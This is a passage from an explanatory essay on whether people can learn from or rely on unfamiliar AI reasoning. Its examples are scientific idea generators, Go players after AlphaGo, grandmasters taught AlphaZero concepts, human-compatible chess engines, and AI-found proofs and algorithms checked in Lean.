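If scientists always pursued the best ideas first, the ideas they left would tend to be worse. Sourati and Evans compare this to an efficient market, where bargains don't last. If science worked this way, the quality of an AI's suggestions should fall as fast as the chance that scientists will pursue them. Sourati and Evans's theoretical estimates of quality fell more slowly, which is evidence against a perfectly efficient market, though these estimates can't replace experiments.

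The random combinations in the study by Artiles and colleagues give the objection some support. Human readers rated these ideas slightly above Gemini's, but the reports based on them ranked last, and two of the ten never led to a report.

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether people later took up the kinds of ideas their system favoured. They rebuilt it using only papers published before 2025 and ranked 1.14 million combinations. They counted how many of 2,424 new combinations from 2025 papers were in the top 10,000. A random selection would include about 21. The last column counts only the new combinations that were among the hardest for existing authors to reach.

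| Weight on unavailability (β) | All combinations found | New and hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 (36 times chance) | 5 (0.8 times) |
| 0.4 | 453 (21 times) | 43 (6.9 times) |
| 0.6 | 31 (1.5 times) | 17 (2.7 times) |
| 0.7 | 10 (0.5 times) | 7 (1.1 times) |

At a weight of 0.4, the system was much better than chance at finding hard-to-reach ideas that researchers went on to publish, so at least some unexplored ideas are worth pursuing. But the system generated its proposals at a weight of 0.7, where it did no better than chance at finding such ideas. Researchers may not have got to those ideas yet, or the ideas may be poor. One year of papers isn't enough to tell which, and Artiles and colleagues say that a proper test would follow the proposals for years.

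Scientists may also have tried an idea and abandoned it. Bao and colleagues found that about three-quarters of abstracts in medicine and social science reported no null results (findings of no effect or no difference). If failures go unpublished, these systems can't distinguish an abandoned idea from one nobody has thought of. Scientists may also avoid an idea because it is dangerous. Artiles and colleagues warn that their method can't detect when this is the reason, and recommend using it in fields with possible harmful uses only after a separate safety analysis.

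Unfamiliar ideas can be worth testing even if they are less likely to work. Suppose 10% of familiar ideas would work and scientists will test nine in ten of them anyway, while only 5% of unfamiliar ideas would work and scientists will test just one in ten. Testing 100 familiar ideas now would add one discovery that nobody would otherwise have made, while testing 100 unfamiliar ones would add 4.5. The familiar ideas would still produce more discoveries in total, and sooner, so a laboratory that wants quick results might reasonably prefer them.

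Scientists seem to share that preference. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, they were more willing to pursue AI ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more than twice as much about whether an idea was likely to be true as about whether it was novel. So even if a system finds ideas that scientists would miss, they may be reluctant to test them.

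## What players and mathematicians have learned from unfamiliar machine reasoning

A Go player can try an AI's strange idea in an afternoon, while scientists may hesitate to spend months on one. Professionals had good reason to try AlphaGo's ideas after it beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee said the program's style was so unusual that it took time to adjust.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

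Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a program stronger than any person, chose its own move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. The quality of the player's move is

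100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the quality is 97.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game at which its sequence of moves no longer matched any earlier game in the records. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first departs from the records at move 10 scores 50.

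Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier, even though the yearly growth in known sequences should push new moves later. The table shows average quality relative to familiar moves played before AlphaGo, adjusted for player and move number.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
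| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.6 points per move is substantial, because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves and so gives away roughly 18 fewer percentage points of winning chances in total. New moves improved almost twice as much as familiar ones, though they were still slightly worse on average. But each game has only one first new move, so if all the games lasted at least 60 moves, those moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty may also have helped indirectly, for example by leading to positions that players handled better, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether it caused the improvement.

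The researchers tested whether players had simply memorised the AI's moves. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games have left all known sequences, and when players had to answer a move that KataGo would not have chosen. Adding 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the earlier records barely changed the rise in novelty, although those moves cover the openings of only about 10,000 games, and players may have studied others. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement. Players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions.

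It is harder to show that AI caused the improvement. Every professional gained access to the new programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Still, a sudden rise in the same year the programs arrived, after decades of little change, is strong evidence. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a 2020 paper on the same question, suggests that players improved by observing the AI's reasoning processes. A player who studies with a Go program can see which moves it considers and how it rates each one, rather than just a list of winning moves.

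These players studied with the programs before their games and then played better on their own. The Go results are evidence that people can learn from unfamiliar reasoning, but they don't show how well people would judge a strange recommendation on the spot.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts inside it that people lacked and teach them to four grandmasters. They worked as follows:

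1. **Find a concept.** They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that separated the two.
2. **Check that it is teachable.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept if this student learned to choose the right moves better than it did by training on random positions.
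3. **Check that it is new.** They kept concepts that AlphaZero's own games captured better than human games did.
4. **Teach it to people.** The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts.

All four grandmasters scored higher on the final positions than on the first ones. They learned from examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words.

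But the study had no control group of players. The comparison with random positions applied only to the AI student. The grandmasters might have improved because the final positions were easier for them, or because they had learned that the obvious move was usually wrong. A better test would have other grandmasters study AlphaZero's play in random positions and then attempt the same final positions. If they improved as much, the benefit would have come from general exposure to AlphaZero, not from the particular concepts.

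The second step discarded any concept that another AI couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only those most likely to be teachable. In Duede and Evans's terms, these concepts are cultural aliens. We therefore can't learn from the study how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from concepts that nobody could teach.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human concepts in another network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. Another possibility is that the network has already used the human concepts by that stage,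 and its deeper layers retain only the information needed to choose a move.

### A partner who has to finish the plan

Chess also provides some of the best evidence for making AI more like people. Commentators use the term "engine move" for a move that only a computer would play, and players who copy one often find they can't follow it up.

The Maia chess programs imitate people instead of trying to play the best move. Each version learned from tens of millions of online games to predict the moves of players at a particular strength. The weakest version imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

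In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used Maia as the weaker partner in two kinds of team chess. In the first, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In the second, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The researchers compared Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with three engines they had adapted to play alongside Maia.

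All three adapted engines beat Leela when both sides had a Maia partner. The top score was 66.5% in the coin-toss game, counting a draw as half a win, and 60% in the piece-naming game. Yet all three were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. One, which searched ahead using only Maia's judgments, scored less than 1% against Leela alone.

The adapted engines did better because they anticipated what a weak player would do. Weak play alone didn't help, since a team in which Maia played both roles lost to Leela and its partner in the piece-naming game, scoring 40%.

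The engines didn't always use this to help their partners, though. Much of their advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The engine that did best at naming pieces led its partner to play slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen alone, but made up for this by leading its opponents into larger mistakes. An adviser to a doctor has no opposing team to trick, so the winning margins overstate how much the same approach would improve advice.

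The partners were also programs. When paired with imitations of 23 individual players, an engine adapted to average players of similar strength scored a median of 53.3% and clearly beat Leela in 18 of the 23 cases. But engines adapted to Maia lost when their partner was a program as weak as Maia with a very different style, so adapting to a partner's skill isn't enough if the engine misjudges how that partner plays.

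An example shows why a partner differs from an adviser. Suppose a brilliant move gives an 80% chance of winning if the same side finds the difficult follow-up, and 30% if it doesn't. A plain move gives 65% no matter who continues. The engine always finds the follow-up. The weaker player finds it one time in five, or four times in five after studying the idea.

| Who makes the next move | After the brilliant move | After the plain move |
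|---|---|---|
| The engine | 80% | 65% |
| Either partner, by coin toss | 60% | 65% |
| The weaker player, without preparation | 40% | 65% |
| The weaker player, after studying the idea | 70% | 65% |

An AI partner that may have to hand over the game at any moment should play moves that are easy to follow, but an adviser can recommend a brilliant move if the player has time to study it or can ask again on the next move. Similarly, a radiologist can act on a program's unfamiliar reason for recalling a patient, because the recall doesn't require the radiologist to continue the program's reasoning. A doctor who adopts an unfamiliar treatment plan may not know what to do next if the patient reacts in a way the plan didn't cover.

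### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on a result without understanding it. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets a computer check every step of a proof. This reduces mathematicians' need to check their work repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. The day after the release, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof.

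People still have to check that the theorem as written in Lean is the one they meant. That is a much smaller job than reading the proof, and it doesn't grow with the proof's length.

Alpöge published no account of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the proof's length, more than 250,000 pages, as the reason, then said that this figure was a joke and the proof was about 60,000 pages long. He also said that he had let it grow because he couldn't make it readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

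The proof's length is poor evidence that Claude reasoned unlike a person. Lean code is written for computers to check, and even a familiar argument can be hard to recognise in it. The mathematicians in Landymore's article are complaining about legibility when they say they can't learn from AI proofs they can't understand. Nobody can judge how strange the main ideas are until somebody explains them.

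The computer check was enough to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already proved many results that assume it is, and they can now treat those results as proven without knowing why the proof works. They can't yet adapt its methods to other problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't awarded the prize. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute's rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

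### An algorithm that people reworked

A month earlier, computer scientists had explained another of Claude's discoveries before a computer had checked it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster methods for two classic problems. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

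The textbook method for 3SUM takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and decades of work had improved it only slightly. The new method takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save roughly 1% of the steps, and the method has so much fixed overhead that it may be useless in practice. The result matters because researchers had assumed that no speedup of this kind was possible, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

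Both problems reduce to something like counting shared acquaintances. Given two large groups of people and many chosen pairs, with one person from each group, the task is to find how many acquaintances in a small third group each pair shares. One could count separately for each chosen pair, or use fast matrix multiplication to get the answers for all possible pairs at once. Claude's algorithm starts from a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the steps that serve only unchosen pairs. The hard part is showing that this skips enough steps to be worthwhile, since many steps serve more than one pair.

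This looks more like an idea that people had missed than one they couldn't have had. Its ingredients were over 40 years old, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success. They write that many researchers regarded the underlying problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, which would have discouraged others from trying. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on a related problem being hard, not to solve 3SUM. Claude instead found a way to solve that related problem, with no human input during the session.

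Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They kept the main algorithm but simplified its presentation, and replaced one of Claude's steps with known results that connected it to more problems. They also turned the algorithm into a method that can prepare the data in advance and then answer questions about pairs as they arrive. They used links that others had proved between problems to get faster methods for many more, such as comparing tree-shaped data and packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. An Anthropic model checked the paper's main results in Lean only after the researchers had finished writing it.

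Reworking the argument also showed that the method needs the third group to be much smaller than the other two. The authors don't know whether it can be extended to groups of similar size. They left out slightly faster versions because those were much more complicated. Another team soon posted *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

The two cases suggest that people can rely on a computer check if they only want to use a result, but need to understand which parts are essential if they want to extend it. The cases aren't a fair test of how much understanding adds, though, because the Riemann proof is newer and far longer.

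### When checking can replace familiar reasoning

Suppose an AI's proofs are right only one time in 100. With a perfect checker, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding a correct proof, and the user never has to judge the AI's reasoning. If the checker also passes 5% of the wrong proofs, the user will be left with about three correct proofs and 15 wrong ones that look just as good. A user who picks one of those 18 will be right only about one time in six. An unreliable adviser can therefore be very useful, but only if the checker is much more reliable.

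Go and chess have no such checker for a single move. Players trust the programs because they win, and can test a suggested move by trying different replies and seeing how the program responds. They can repeat this hundreds of times from the same position, losing only time, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. By contrast, a doctor can't treat the same patient twice to compare two recommendations.

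Little everyday advice meets these conditions. A biopsy can check a mark on a mammogram, but it is invasive, and most of the marks that radiologists disagree with are false alarms. A biopsy also can't reveal a cancer that nobody marked. Someone deciding whether to change careers may have to wait years to learn how their choice turned out, and never learn how the other would have. Proposals from scientific idea generators fall in between, because a laboratory can test them, but often slowly and at great expense.

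Some ordinary advice is easy to check. A programmer can run tests on code, and a lawyer can look up a case that an AI cites. If the check covers everything that could go wrong, it matters little whether the adviser reasons as people do. Training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow could make answers to more questions checkable, but only where the training problems have known answers.

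People can often check only part of an AI adviser's advice. A client can verify an AI financial adviser's arithmetic in minutes, but not its forecast of interest rates over the next 20 years, and the recommendation may depend mostly on that forecast.
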